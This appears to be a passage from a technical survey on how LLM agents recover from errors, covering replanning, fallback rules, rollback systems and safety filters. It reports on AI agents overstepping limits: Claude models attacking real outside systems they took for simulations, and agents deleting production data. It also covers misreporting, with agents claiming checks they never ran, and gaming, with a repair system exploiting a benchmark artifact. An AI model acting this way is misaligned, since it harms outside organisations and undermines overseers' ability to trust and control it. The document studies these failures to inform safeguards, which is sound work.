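Each figure is uncertain by about 3 to 5 points, so the gains of 6 and 8 points in the rows with the solver could be due to chance. The gains of 26 and 23 points in the rows without it are too large for that. Replanning helped most when the agent had no solver to give it a good initial plan.

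Their theory helps explain why so many puzzles remained unsolved. They call an action viable if the agent can still reach the goal after it. Suppose the agent plans a non-viable action with probability ε at each step and always carries out what it planned. Over T steps, its chance of success is then at most (1 − ε)^T. If the graph offers d different actions at each step and the solver always finds a viable one when there is one, the limit becomes

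(1 − ε^d)^T.

For ε = 20% and twenty steps, using two candidate plans instead of one raises the limit from about 1% to 44%. The formula assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, which is doubtful when one model generates all the plans. Using eight plans instead of four lowered the success rate. The formula doesn't include replanning because no plan can succeed after a non-viable action. Replanning can only help the agent avoid the next such action.

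Better models make fewer of these mistakes. With GPT-5-nano, the system solved 98% of the puzzles and ReAct solved 66%. Replanning is harder when the agent doesn't know all the constraints in advance. *AdaPlanBench* (2026) tests ten leading models on tasks where they discover constraints only through feedback. The best model reached 67.75% accuracy, and performance fell as the constraints accumulated.

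In October 2026, Lu and colleagues presented an MPC-inspired agent that compares up to eight candidate actions at each step. It also stores earlier results and uses them to improve its proposals and predictions. The table gives the share of tasks solved at the first attempt.

| Language model | ALFWorld, ReAct | ALFWorld, MPC-inspired | ScienceWorld, ReAct | ScienceWorld, MPC-inspired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
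| Gemma-4-26B | 20.1% | 65.7% | 31.1% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.9% | 28.4% | 34.4% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.8% | 64.9% | 52.2% | 56.7% |

Comparing actions accounts for less of the large gains in ALFWorld than the design suggests. With Gemma and only one candidate per step, the agent still solved 60.4% of the tasks. Without its memory, it solved 56.7%. Much of the remaining lead over ReAct probably comes from the extra reasoning before each action, which also increases the time per step from 0.5 to 6.7 seconds.

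Lu and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the chosen action can be than the best one. On the agent's cost scale of 0 to 100, the average excess cost at one step is at most

selection gap + coverage gap + 2ε + λ log N.

The selection gap measures how far the final choice departs from the calculated weights, and the coverage gap is positive if the best action was not among the N candidates. ε is the largest error in any cost estimate, and λ controls how strongly the agent favours low costs. With λ = 10 and eight candidates, the last term is about 21 points. If every estimate is also within 10 points of the truth, the last two terms add up to about 41 points. The agent cannot check whether its estimates are that accurate, because it never learns the true costs. The bound applies to an average, so it doesn't rule out any particular action.

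### Four conditions for repairing an error

Replanning repairs an error only if the agent can see the error, sees it in time, changes its belief and can still undo the damage. Each of these can fail in ordinary software work:

- *The error is invisible.* An agent changes a server setting that also switches off the nightly backups. Every later command returns what the agent predicted, so nothing prompts a new plan. A check like TAPE's would miss this too if the merged states left out the backup schedule.
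- *The agent sees it too late.* An agent rents 40 machines instead of 4, at $1 an hour each, from a provider that updates its bill once a day. The bill reaches $960 before the agent sees it, even if the agent replans every minute.
- *The agent keeps its belief.* Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the next 81 turns waiting for an answer. Two of the results it received displayed evidence of the mistake.
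- *The damage is permanent.* An agent emails one customer a file with every customer's address. It notices immediately, but cannot make the recipient forget what was in the file.

If each condition holds in 90% of the cases in which the earlier ones hold, replanning repairs 0.9^4, or about 66%, of errors.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of the runs, some message or result contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs. In 19 they acknowledged it but carried on, and in 41 they never mentioned it. The agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or replanning, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the problem came back in another form.

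These figures can't show how often replanning works, because they cover only failures and so exclude any run that replanning rescued. No person has checked the annotations. The third condition still looks like a serious weakness, because the necessary information was so often available. The study provides little evidence about permanent damage, because in 92 of the runs no action changed a shared or outside system.

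### A belief that observation did not correct

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' real systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the model read the result of every action before choosing the next.

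In its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic regarded the cases as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. Anthropic now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased and that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

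Claude Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its run. Anthropic later showed the results to other copies of the model one at a time, and these copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognized only 1% as signs of the real internet. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real.

A planner that tracks a set B of possible states could make the same mistake. If it wrongly assumes at the start that everything is simulated, B leaves out the true state. An empty B would reveal the error, but a simulation that is elaborate enough could produce almost any observation, so B never becomes empty.

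Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. At one decision point, the model said the system might be real in about 11% of replays, rising to 88% when there were clearer signs that it was. The model still went ahead in about 45% of replays, with or without those signs. It abandoned its original course of action every time only when told explicitly that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

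The model's own recent actions also weakened the effect of new information. Reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in 40% when three of its own turns came in between.

The company doubts that the model's stated belief was entirely genuine. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when it was promised privacy and 13% otherwise. In one replay, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to 1 or 2% when asked why it was continuing. A planner that accepts only actions that are safe in every possible state would have stopped at either estimate.

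Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise covered it. Only feedback that addressed this assumption substantially changed its behavior. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which the model engaged with the target from about 69% to 23%, and the remaining engagement was mostly limited to reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the share to zero.

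Sometimes the agent also lacked a way to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own task impossible and tried to quit eight times, but the quit command didn't work. In another case, an internal research model went beyond its assigned target after that target had shut down. When Anthropic replayed this moment with an explicit option to end the task without penalty, the model gave up within four turns every time.

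Newer models behave better in simulated versions of these exercises. Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Those rates are hard to apply to real systems, because the tests were simulated and the models did harm only when they treated the situation as fake in some way.

### Correction without a guarantee

Frequent checks help most if the agent's chances of noticing an error are independent. Suppose the agent has three steps to repair an error and an 80% chance of noticing it at each step. If those chances are independent, the probability that it misses the error all three times is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if a false belief makes it misread the first result, it will probably misread the next two for the same reason, and the probability of missing the error all three times stays close to 20%.

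Anthropic faced this uncertainty with the internal research model, which eventually recognized that a company was real and stopped. In replays from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If successive groups of ten actions were independent, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If they were strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

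Replanning alone therefore doesn't guarantee safety. It can keep a recoverable error from growing, but only after the error has had its first effect. Recursive feasibility is a stronger requirement: before each action, the planner has to establish that every possible result leaves it a safe way to continue. In the migration, the agent can correct a failed transfer or an unexpected bill as long as the old copy exists and some money is left. But if it deletes the old copy and the new one turns out to be incomplete, the next observation comes too late for it to recover the missing data.

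## Can an agent always keep a safe way back?

Recursive feasibility is easier to apply to software than tubes are, because its proof doesn't require a way to measure the distance between two states. For an agent that works with files, accounts and websites, it means permitting an action only if a tested fallback will still exist after every possible outcome. This rule can protect the last copy of a database without any numerical bound on the language model's errors, but someone has to list everything an action can do and supply a fallback that works.

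### The fallback rule

Let R be a set of states in which all the constraints hold and a fallback policy is ready to take over. As before, F(x, u) contains every state that might follow when the agent takes action u in state x. A program checks each action the language model proposes. It carries out the action only if every state in F(x, u) is in R, and otherwise takes the fallback policy's action. If the agent isn't sure which state it is in, the action must pass this test for every state the agent might be in.

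The system then stays in R for as long as it runs, provided that:

- it starts in R, and every action goes through the check;
- F leaves out no outcome, including failures, delayed effects and changes that other people make;
- the set of states the agent considers possible includes the true one;
- from every state in R, the fallback policy's next action can lead only to states in R.

As in the earlier proof of recursive feasibility, every step leads to a state from which another safe step exists. The system will stay in R even if every prediction the language model makes is wrong. Only constraints on countable things, such as money, still require a number for the most that each action can use. The rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish its job, because an agent that always falls back follows the rule without doing anything useful.

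*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines the viability kernel, the largest possible R, which the elimination procedure finds when the set of states is finite. It also adds a ledger, so that an action is available only if the agent has the resources for it. A designer can choose a smaller R that contains only states with a tested fallback. This blocks more actions but is much easier to justify.

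### The rule applied to the migration

Suppose cancelling the new server, the fallback described earlier, costs $30. The agent can also hand the server over to the company, which pays the rent from its ordinary budget. R contains the states in which at least one of these fallbacks works and the agent can afford it.

| Action | Outcomes to allow for | Fallback afterwards | Condition for permitting it |
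|---|---|---|---|
| Rent the new server | Rented, not rented, or rented without a reply | Cancel it | At least $30 remains in the worst case |
| Copy a batch | Complete, partial, absent or still running | Cancel the new server | The command can only read from the old server, and $30 remains |
| Verify the new copy and test a restore | Pass, fail or no result | Cancel the new server | The tests cannot change either copy, and $30 remains |
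| Send customers to the new server | Some new orders exist only there | Hand over the new server | The new copy has passed both tests |
| Delete the old copy | Deleted, partly deleted or untouched | Hand over the new server | The new copy is still intact, and the command cannot reach it |

To test the restore, the agent loads the new copy into an empty database on a third machine, compares the records with the originals and runs the company's usual queries. This catches problems that checking the files alone could miss, such as a missing encryption key.

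Nobody can undo the deletion in the last row, but the rule still permits it because the company has a working database after every listed outcome. An agent required to keep a way back to its starting point could never finish the move.

A fallback can also expire. Once customers place orders on the new server, the old copy no longer contains all the records, so cancelling the new server would lose data. The agent has to either send each new order to both servers or rely on handing over the new server from then on.

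Recent incidents show why an untested backup is a poor fallback. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, which then couldn't air.

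### Which actions can an agent undo?

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) proposes five classes for an agent's actions. The last two columns of the table below show how the classes apply to the migration and the fallback rule.

| Class | Criterion | Example | What a fallback needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a log | Nothing new |
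| R1, restorable | The agent can bring back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | The saved copy |
| R2, compensable | A known action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Renting a server with a cancellation fee | Money for the fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who may log in | Somebody who responds in time |
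| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Emailing customers | A state that is safe without going back |

An action belongs in R1 only if somebody has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent has the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet only the first of these requirements.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to software. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they labelled 31 as restorable and 115 as irreversible. These are draft labels, prepared with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, also with AI assistance, and gave 75 the same rating as the draft and rated 67 as less reversible. The drafts are therefore more likely to overstate than to understate how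 much an agent can undo.

Asking a person to approve every action in classes R2 to R4 would interrupt most tasks. Of the 770 ordinary tasks an agent completed in recorded benchmark runs, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval.

An undo can also destroy other people's work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a colleague later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased the colleague's change in all four test files, while merging the two versions removed only the agent's edit. In another, an agent created a table and somebody else later added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also deleted that row. In Git, which records versions of files, the documented undo command removed a colleague's newer version from the branch and kept the agent's.

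These tests used small artificial examples, so they don't measure how often such losses occur, but they show that F has to cover the fallback's own effects, including its effects on changes made since the checkpoint. A safer undo first checks whether anyone has since changed the same data, and stops if so.

### What checkpoints, transactions and compensation supply

Using a terminal set requires states in which a plan may end, a rule for staying safe there, and a check that the plan ends in one of them. Software already has partial versions of all three.

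A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the state that the agent can restore as its fallback action. Restoring it recovers only what was saved, and the checkpoint belongs in the terminal set only if the saved state was safe.

A *transaction* is a group of actions that take effect together or not at all, so the system can check the combined result before anyone outside relies on it. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this to a whole sequence of an agent's steps and keeps their effects only after validating them. *Cordon* (2026) separates local changes, which it can undo, from effects such as messages and network requests. According to *Janus* (2026), Cordon holds those outside effects in an outbox until the whole task has passed its checks.

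When nobody can restore the earlier state, an agent can fall back on a *compensating action*. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of a trip in which the agent can get a refund for a flight and cancel a hotel for a fee, but can't recall a confirmation email. Its system therefore sends the email only after everything else has succeeded. The agent also has to keep the hotel's cancellation fee in reserve from the moment it books the room.

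Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced this approach in 1987 under the name *sagas*. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a long transaction can slow down other work or force other transactions to be undone along with it. A saga splits the long transaction into short ones, each with its own compensating action. Some newer systems ask a language model to find the compensating action and its inputs after something goes wrong, and *RAC* warns that the model can invent either one. Under the fallback rule, the designer would choose and test both in advance.

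Few agents have any of this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and describes rollback as the rarest capability.

### STRATUS: undo a repair that made things worse

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a system that repairs faults in cloud services. One agent detects the fault, a second diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and a fourth undoes the repair if it fails. The system measures the severity of the current state as a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service agreements and unhealthy machines. Each repair is a transaction:

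1. Record the current state and its severity.
2. Carry out at most 20 commands.
3. Keep the result if the severity is no higher than before. Otherwise, undo the commands in reverse order.

By induction, the severity after each repair is never higher than when the fault appeared. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing restores the recorded state exactly. To support the second assumption, the system rejects any command it can't undo or replaces it with one it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

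With GPT-4o, the system solved 9 of 13 repair problems in one benchmark, compared with 6 for the best competing agent. It solved 2 with a single attempt, and 3 when it could retry without undoing the failed attempt. Most of the benefit of retrying therefore came from undoing failed attempts, although 13 problems is a small sample. In a second benchmark it solved half of 18 problems, but in eight cases it exploited the fact that restarting a component removed the artificial fault. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work for real faults. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that other such agents are now in production, but that every report about one comes from the operator that built it.

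The guarantee is weaker than recursive feasibility in two ways. First, it allows the state to get worse during a repair. In one of the paper's examples, the severity rises from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. A constraint that must hold at every step, such as keeping a verified copy, could be broken before the undo. Second, undoing a repair only returns the service to its original fault, so customers may still be unable to use it.

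The severity score can also miss damage. A repair that deleted a backup might not trigger an alert, so the system could accept it. Only the system's restrictions on commands would prevent that.

### AgentRewind: restore the agent and its files together

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint each time the language model makes a decision. Each checkpoint contains the agent's context (the text the model has in front of it) and the files in its workspace. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the context and files from that checkpoint and adds the note to the context.

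They tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements, using GPT-5.4:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Restores both but keeps no note | 51.2% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |

Restoring only the context was worse than never rewinding. The agent's context then describes an earlier state than the files it is working with, so its belief about the current state is false.

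One task required the agent to leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. Without rewinding, the agent overwrote them and then compensated by creating new damaged files. These produced the right error messages, but their contents differed from the originals, which the task required. The full system returned to the checkpoint just before the mistake and completed the task.

Rewinding does not guarantee recovery, even in a closed workspace. Starting from 50 runs that had already failed, the agent reached a solution in 30% with rewinding and 8% without it. Rewinding also depended on a checking program, which most companies don't have, to identify the first unmet requirement after each submission.

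*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds a second language model that reviews the run at intervals, so the agent doesn't have to notice by itself that it is stuck. The system tries to return to the latest checkpoint without the cause of the failure. It keeps general lessons, but treats observations that depended on undone actions as records of the past that need to be checked again. In the migration, after a return to batch 5, "the new server holds 12 batches" would be false, but "this tool reports success too early" would still be useful. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points.

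### POLAR: find the way back before acting

STRATUS and AgentRewind recover after an action. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a recovery sequence before the agent may act, which is closer to the fallback rule. A person first describes how each tool's effects can be reversed. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a compensating action scores lower depending on what it leaves behind, and an irreversible action scores 0. Before each call that would change something, the system searches for a sequence of inverse steps that fits the current records. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system blocks the call if that score is below 0.80 or it finds no complete sequence.

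This score is not the probability that recovery works. If a sequence had five steps and each independently worked 90% of the time, the whole sequence would work only 59% of the time (0.9^5), though a weakest-step score would still be 0.90. The system also never carries out or simulates the sequence, which Kang and colleagues describe as a hypothesis.

The tests used six language models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. With the system, the average score for completing tasks rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. It rose from 0.351 to 0.462 for Qwen3-8B at the airline, but fell from 0.455 to 0.213 for the larger GPT-OSS-120B at the shop. At the shop, the system often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may have been entitled to request.

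The search may contribute little. One version of the system recognized only exact inverses. The airline had none, so this version blocked almost every change, yet it improved Qwen3-8B's score by about as much as the full system did (0.087 compared with 0.080). The researchers also didn't label which blocked calls would have done harm. The test therefore doesn't show that POLAR prevents harm, or that finding a recovery sequence is better than refusing.

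### Effects that a restore leaves in place

Zhuang and colleagues state that their system can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, so a restore can produce a state that never existed before. Suppose the agent saves a checkpoint, pays a $200 invoice and then crashes. After the restore, its own records don't include the payment, but the money has gone. A fallback tested at the checkpoint may not work in this new state.

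*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) documents how restoring an agent to an earlier state can duplicate its transactions. An ordinary program usually repeats a request exactly after a restore, so the receiving service can recognize the duplicate. A language model rewrites the request and may give it a new reference number, in which case the service accepts it as a new transaction. In a simulated bank, this caused a duplicate payment in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The researchers also found reports of repeated or leftover effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

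A restored agent may also hold a single-use approval that it has already used. In the tests, services that record used approvals rejected every attempt to reuse one.

The proposed remedy is a log of irreversible effects that a restore does not erase. When the restored agent makes a call, a separate language model compares it with the log:

- If the call means the same as an earlier one, the system returns the recorded result without repeating the action.
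- If the meaning differs, for example because the recipient has changed, the system blocks the call and shows the agent the earlier one. The agent can proceed only by explicitly starting a new branch of work.
- If the call would reuse a spent approval, the system tells the agent before it tries.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues haven't built or tested this remedy, and they note that the comparing model could make mistakes. Reusing a stored idempotency key would be more dependable where the service accepts one, but the key has to be in the log too, because restoring the agent to an earlier point would erase a key kept only in its context. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* adds that if a service doesn't check for duplicates, an agent can't make up for that just by saving its own request. *Agent libOS* similarly concludes that existing systems'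 guarantees either depend on a specific mechanism for each outside effect or exclude outside calls.

### When the fallback fails or waiting does harm

A compensating action can itself fail. For example, the refund service may be down, or the deadline for free cancellation may have passed.

Under the fallback rule, F must include these failures, and the state after each one must also be in R. This is possible if the agent can safely wait and try again, but not if the first failure already breaks a constraint. The state must also include deadlines, because a booking that the agent can cancel today may be irreversible tomorrow.

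Doing nothing is a valid fallback only if the constraints still hold while the agent waits. Suppose the agent in the migration has $60 left, rent costs $2 a day and cancelling costs $30. It can wait 15 days for an answer, and then it has to cancel. A fallback that ends with "ask a person" therefore needs a deadline and an automatic action if the deadline passes. In an outage like those that STRATUS handles, even a short wait does harm. Every available action may then violate some constraint, in which case the rule can't keep the agent safe.

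Some researchers train a separate recovery policy instead of writing one, but the rule would require the same evidence that the trained policy works from every state in R.

### Which errors a way back can reach

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed long-horizon runs. In 35 of them, restoring the agent's own state to the point just before the error would have been enough to repair the run. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it after a restore. In the other four, the error had already spread to state that the agents shared.

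The errors also entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and typically became visible much later. An agent that keeps only its latest checkpoints may therefore have none from before the error. The right checkpoint is hard to choose even with hindsight. In 37 of 88 runs, the language model that annotated the runs for the study placed the error's origin earlier than the step people had marked as decisive.

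The study also counts the runs in which each safeguard would have both detected the error and been able to act on it. The count is 70 for an independent judge that reads the evidence, 64 for a written agreement on the task and its limits, and 41 for checking beliefs against the environment. It is only one for checkpoints, presumably because they can help repair an error but can't detect it. These counts are judgments about recorded runs, since nobody repeated the runs with the safeguards in place. They also provide little evidence about compensation, because so few of the runs affected outside systems.

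The fallback rule checks each action before it happens, so it doesn't have to detect a bad plan. If the agent planned to delete the old copy too early, the program would block the deletion, whatever the reason for the mistake. But in 25 of the failed runs, the original error was a fabrication, such as the agent claiming to have verified something it had never checked. The program must therefore get the results of the copy check and the restore test directly from the tools that ran them, never from the agent's report. The program also can't correct the company's instructions, so if they name the wrong database, the agent can move that database without breaking any rules.

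## Can a safety filter around the language model supply the guarantee?

A safety filter can keep an agent within its limits whatever the language model proposes, if the filter has a correct model of what actions do and a fallback policy that works. Researchers have proved that such filters work for robots with known dynamics and, in late 2026, for narrow kinds of software work. When nobody can write down a model of what actions do, researchers train the filter on simulated outcomes instead, but then they have no proof that it will keep the agent within its limits.

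### How model predictive shielding works

The fallback rule requires a set of states from which the fallback works. Computing that set in advance can be impossible for a robot with many state variables. The method in Bastani (2019), *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, checks one state at a time instead, while the robot is running:

1. Simulate the planner's proposed action to find the next state.
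2. From that state, simulate the fallback policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated fallback reaches an invariant set without breaking a limit on the way, carry out the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, carry out the fallback policy's action from the current state.

The car that is 13 metres from a wall at speed 4, on a dry road, has braking as its fallback. Suppose its planner is so bad that it proposes coasting at every step. Coasting would take the car to 9 metres at speed 4, and in the simulation it hits the wall even if it brakes from there, so the filter brakes now. This takes the car to 9 metres at speed 3. Coasting would then take it to 6 metres at speed 3, where it would have just enough room to stop, so the filter allows it. The filter rejects every later proposal to coast, and the car stops exactly at the wall.

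The proof is by induction, as for recursive feasibility. If the filter accepts the planner's action, the simulation has shown that the fallback also works from the next state. If it rejects the action, the car takes the first step of a recovery that already works. The car only has to start in a state from which the fallback works.

As with the fallback rule, safety doesn't depend on the quality of the planner. A bad planner only makes the filter intervene more often. The filter can also stop a simulation that takes too long, because it then treats the action as unsafe and uses the fallback.

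Bastani builds the fallback from a recovery policy, which brings the robot to rest, and a second policy, which holds it there. Only the second policy needs a proof. The recovery policy can be a neural network because the filter simulates its behaviour before relying on it. If the network is poor, the simulations fail more often and the robot moves more cautiously.

### The filter's own model

Bastani assumes that the simulation's equations are exact, that nothing happens at random and that the robot perceives its surroundings accurately. A filter that used the dry-road equations on the wet road could approve a coasting step that leaves the car unable to stop in time.

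*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) extends the filter to random disturbances. The filter simulates the fallback many times from the same state and draws a box around the simulated positions at each step. It then tightens the limits by the size of the boxes, as in tube MPC. If a state passes, the fallback would bring the robot safely to rest with probability at least 1 − ε, except for a small chance, δ, that the sample was misleading. Both probabilities depend on knowing the distribution of the disturbances, so neither holds if the real wind is stronger than the simulated wind.

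The filter moves the need for an accurate model from the planner to a smaller component. This helps a great deal if the filter's model is a set of tested equations, but much less if the filter uses a language model to predict what will happen, because the guarantee then depends again on the accuracy of a language model's predictions.

### Language models above certified controllers

In robots and vehicles, the language model usually sits above a certified controller, one proven to keep the system stable or within its limits. The language model may take seconds or minutes to choose a goal or setting, while the controller corrects the motion every few milliseconds. If a call to the language model times out, the controller keeps the last setting.

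Du and Chan sort such systems by what the language model does, and find that the guarantees weaken as it gets closer to the motors:

| Role of the language model | Example | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Writes something that engineers verify before use | Code for an industrial controller | The full classical guarantee |
| Sets goals, limits or settings during operation | Adjusting the MPC settings of a car | The stability of the controller underneath |
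| Chooses the movements itself | A robot model that turns images and text into motor commands | Only what an outside filter enforces |

An outside filter can adjust an action instead of replacing it entirely. Many filters for vehicles use a *control barrier function*, h, which is positive or zero in safe states. The filter considers only permitted actions that keep the rate of change of h at or above −α(h), where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. It picks the one closest to the proposed action. This rule lets h fall quickly when the vehicle is far from the safety limit, but not at all at the limit, where h is zero. The filter therefore leaves most commands alone and changes them more as the vehicle approaches danger.

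Du and Chan think the best current trade-off between performance and safety is to let the language model choose goals, limits or settings for a controller. But certifying the controller for each setting separately does not guarantee that it stays safe when the setting changes. They report that researchers have largely not analysed this problem, either for changes of goals and limits or for switches between operating modes.

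### When the language model changes the goal or the rules

Suppose a heating controller can change a room's temperature by 1 degree per step. It plans five steps ahead, and every plan must end at the target. The room is at 20 degrees and the target is 22, so the controller has a valid plan. If the language model raises the target to 30, no five-step plan can reach it, and the proof of recursive feasibility no longer applies because it assumes a fixed target.

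One remedy is to let the controller choose a temporary target. It can aim for 25 degrees first, then 26 after the next step, and so on until it reaches 30. *Output Consensus on Periodic References for Constrained Multi-agent Systems* (2026) uses temporary targets for groups of machines. The constraints in its planning problem don't contain the requested target, so no request can make the problem unsolvable.

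Another is a *reference governor*, a component that sits between the request and the controller. If the target in force is g and the requested one is r, the governor applies

g + κ(r − g),

with κ between 0 and 1, and chooses κ so that the predicted response stays within the limits. It can always fall back on κ = 0, which keeps the old target. *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility* (2026) moves the target gradually in a similar way, and also requires that the system can come to rest at each intermediate target without breaking a limit. But *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) points out that the fallback can fail if the prediction model changes during operation, because the old target may be unsafe according to the new model.

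Switching modes can cause the same problem. Suppose the language model reads a weather report and switches the car from its dry-road controller to its wet-road one when the car is 12 metres from the wall at speed 4. The dry-road controller needs 10 metres to stop, so it has a valid plan, but the wet-road controller needs 14 and has none. If the road is still dry, a filter can postpone the switch. After two steps of braking, the car is 5 metres from the wall at speed 2, which leaves just enough room for the wet-road controller to take over. If the road is already wet, postponing the switch doesn't help, because the filter can't delay the change in the road and the car may already be unable to stop in time.

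The language model may also loosen a limit by mistake, for example by entering a top speed of 100 instead of 10. A certified controller will enforce whatever limit it is given, even a wrong one. The most important limits therefore have to be set where the language model cannot change them.

### Learning a filter from outcomes

A software agent rarely has equations like the car's. Pandya and colleagues instead train a small language model, which they call ReGuard, to act as both the monitor and the fallback policy.

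The filter sees only text, such as the description of a road or the contents of a web page. It encodes its recent observations and actions as a latent state z. The *latent safe set* contains every z from which some policy can avoid failure at all later times. To find this set, they use a margin ℓ(s), which is positive when the true state s is safe and negative when it has failed. The *safety value function* is

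V(z) = max over policies of the smallest ℓ(s) at any later time.

V(z) measures how close the agent comes to failure from z if it acts as safely as possible. If V(z) is zero or more, z is in the safe set. If it is negative, failure is unavoidable. For example, a shopping cart has a negative value if it stays over budget no matter which items the agent can still remove.

A one-step equation links each value to the next:

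V(z) = max over actions of min{ℓ(s⁺), average V(z⁺)},

where s⁺ and z⁺ are the next true and latent states. The quantity inside the maximum, Q(z, a), scores a single action a. ReGuard lets an action through if its score is positive and otherwise takes the action with the highest score. In contrast to most guardrails for language models, it therefore always has something to do when it rejects an action.

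During training, the simulator supplies the margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The filter learns from the results of its actions, so nobody has to label text as safe or unsafe. Training took 66 hours on one graphics card for the driving task and 150 hours for the shopping task.

Two features of the equations make the score weaker than a worst-case bound. The first is the average over next states. If an action has a 90% chance of leading to a value of 2 and a 10% chance of leading to −5, the average is 1.3 and the action passes. The second is a discount factor of 0.99, which training needs to converge. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure n steps later and −1 from then on. The discounted score is then 1 − 2 × 0.99ⁿ, which is positive if n is at least 69, so an agent could look safe even though it cannot avoid failing.

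### How well ReGuard recovered

In the driving test, a simulated car moves at a constant speed past two obstacles, and the model chooses every half second whether to steer left, right or straight. The car can't stop, so refusing to act doesn't keep it safe. In the results below, each model steers at every step, so the test measures how well it recovers rather than how well it supervises another driver.

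| Who steers | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed nearly as well as the filter that had full information, although it had only text and was far smaller than GPT-4o. This is good evidence that training on outcomes can teach a small model to recover in a world it was trained in. The comparison with larger models is less useful now, because they were not trained on the task and are old by the standards of late 2026.

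ReGuard had a serious weakness as a monitor. It recognised 99% of the actions from which its fallback policy could recover, but only 56% of those from which it could not, so it approved the other 44%. Pandya and colleagues explain that the filter overestimates its ability to recover. Its overall score for judging whether a state was safe was 0.99, so a high overall score can hide poor performance in the dangerous cases. Model predictive shielding would have avoided this error in the same simulated world if it had known the true state, because it would have run the fallback policy and found that it failed.

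In the shopping test, ReGuard got seven of the eight starting carts (87.5%) under budget, and so did GPT-4o without special training. The untrained version of ReGuard's model got five under budget. With so few carts, a 95% confidence interval for ReGuard's true success rate runs from about 47% to nearly 100%.

A third test used the model as an adviser to a simulated human driver, so the filter could not enforce its fallback. When ReGuard gave advice only at moments it classified as dangerous, the driver's success rate rose from 45% to 64%. With a driver who listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the rate rose from 26% to 42%, and 57% of the runs still failed.

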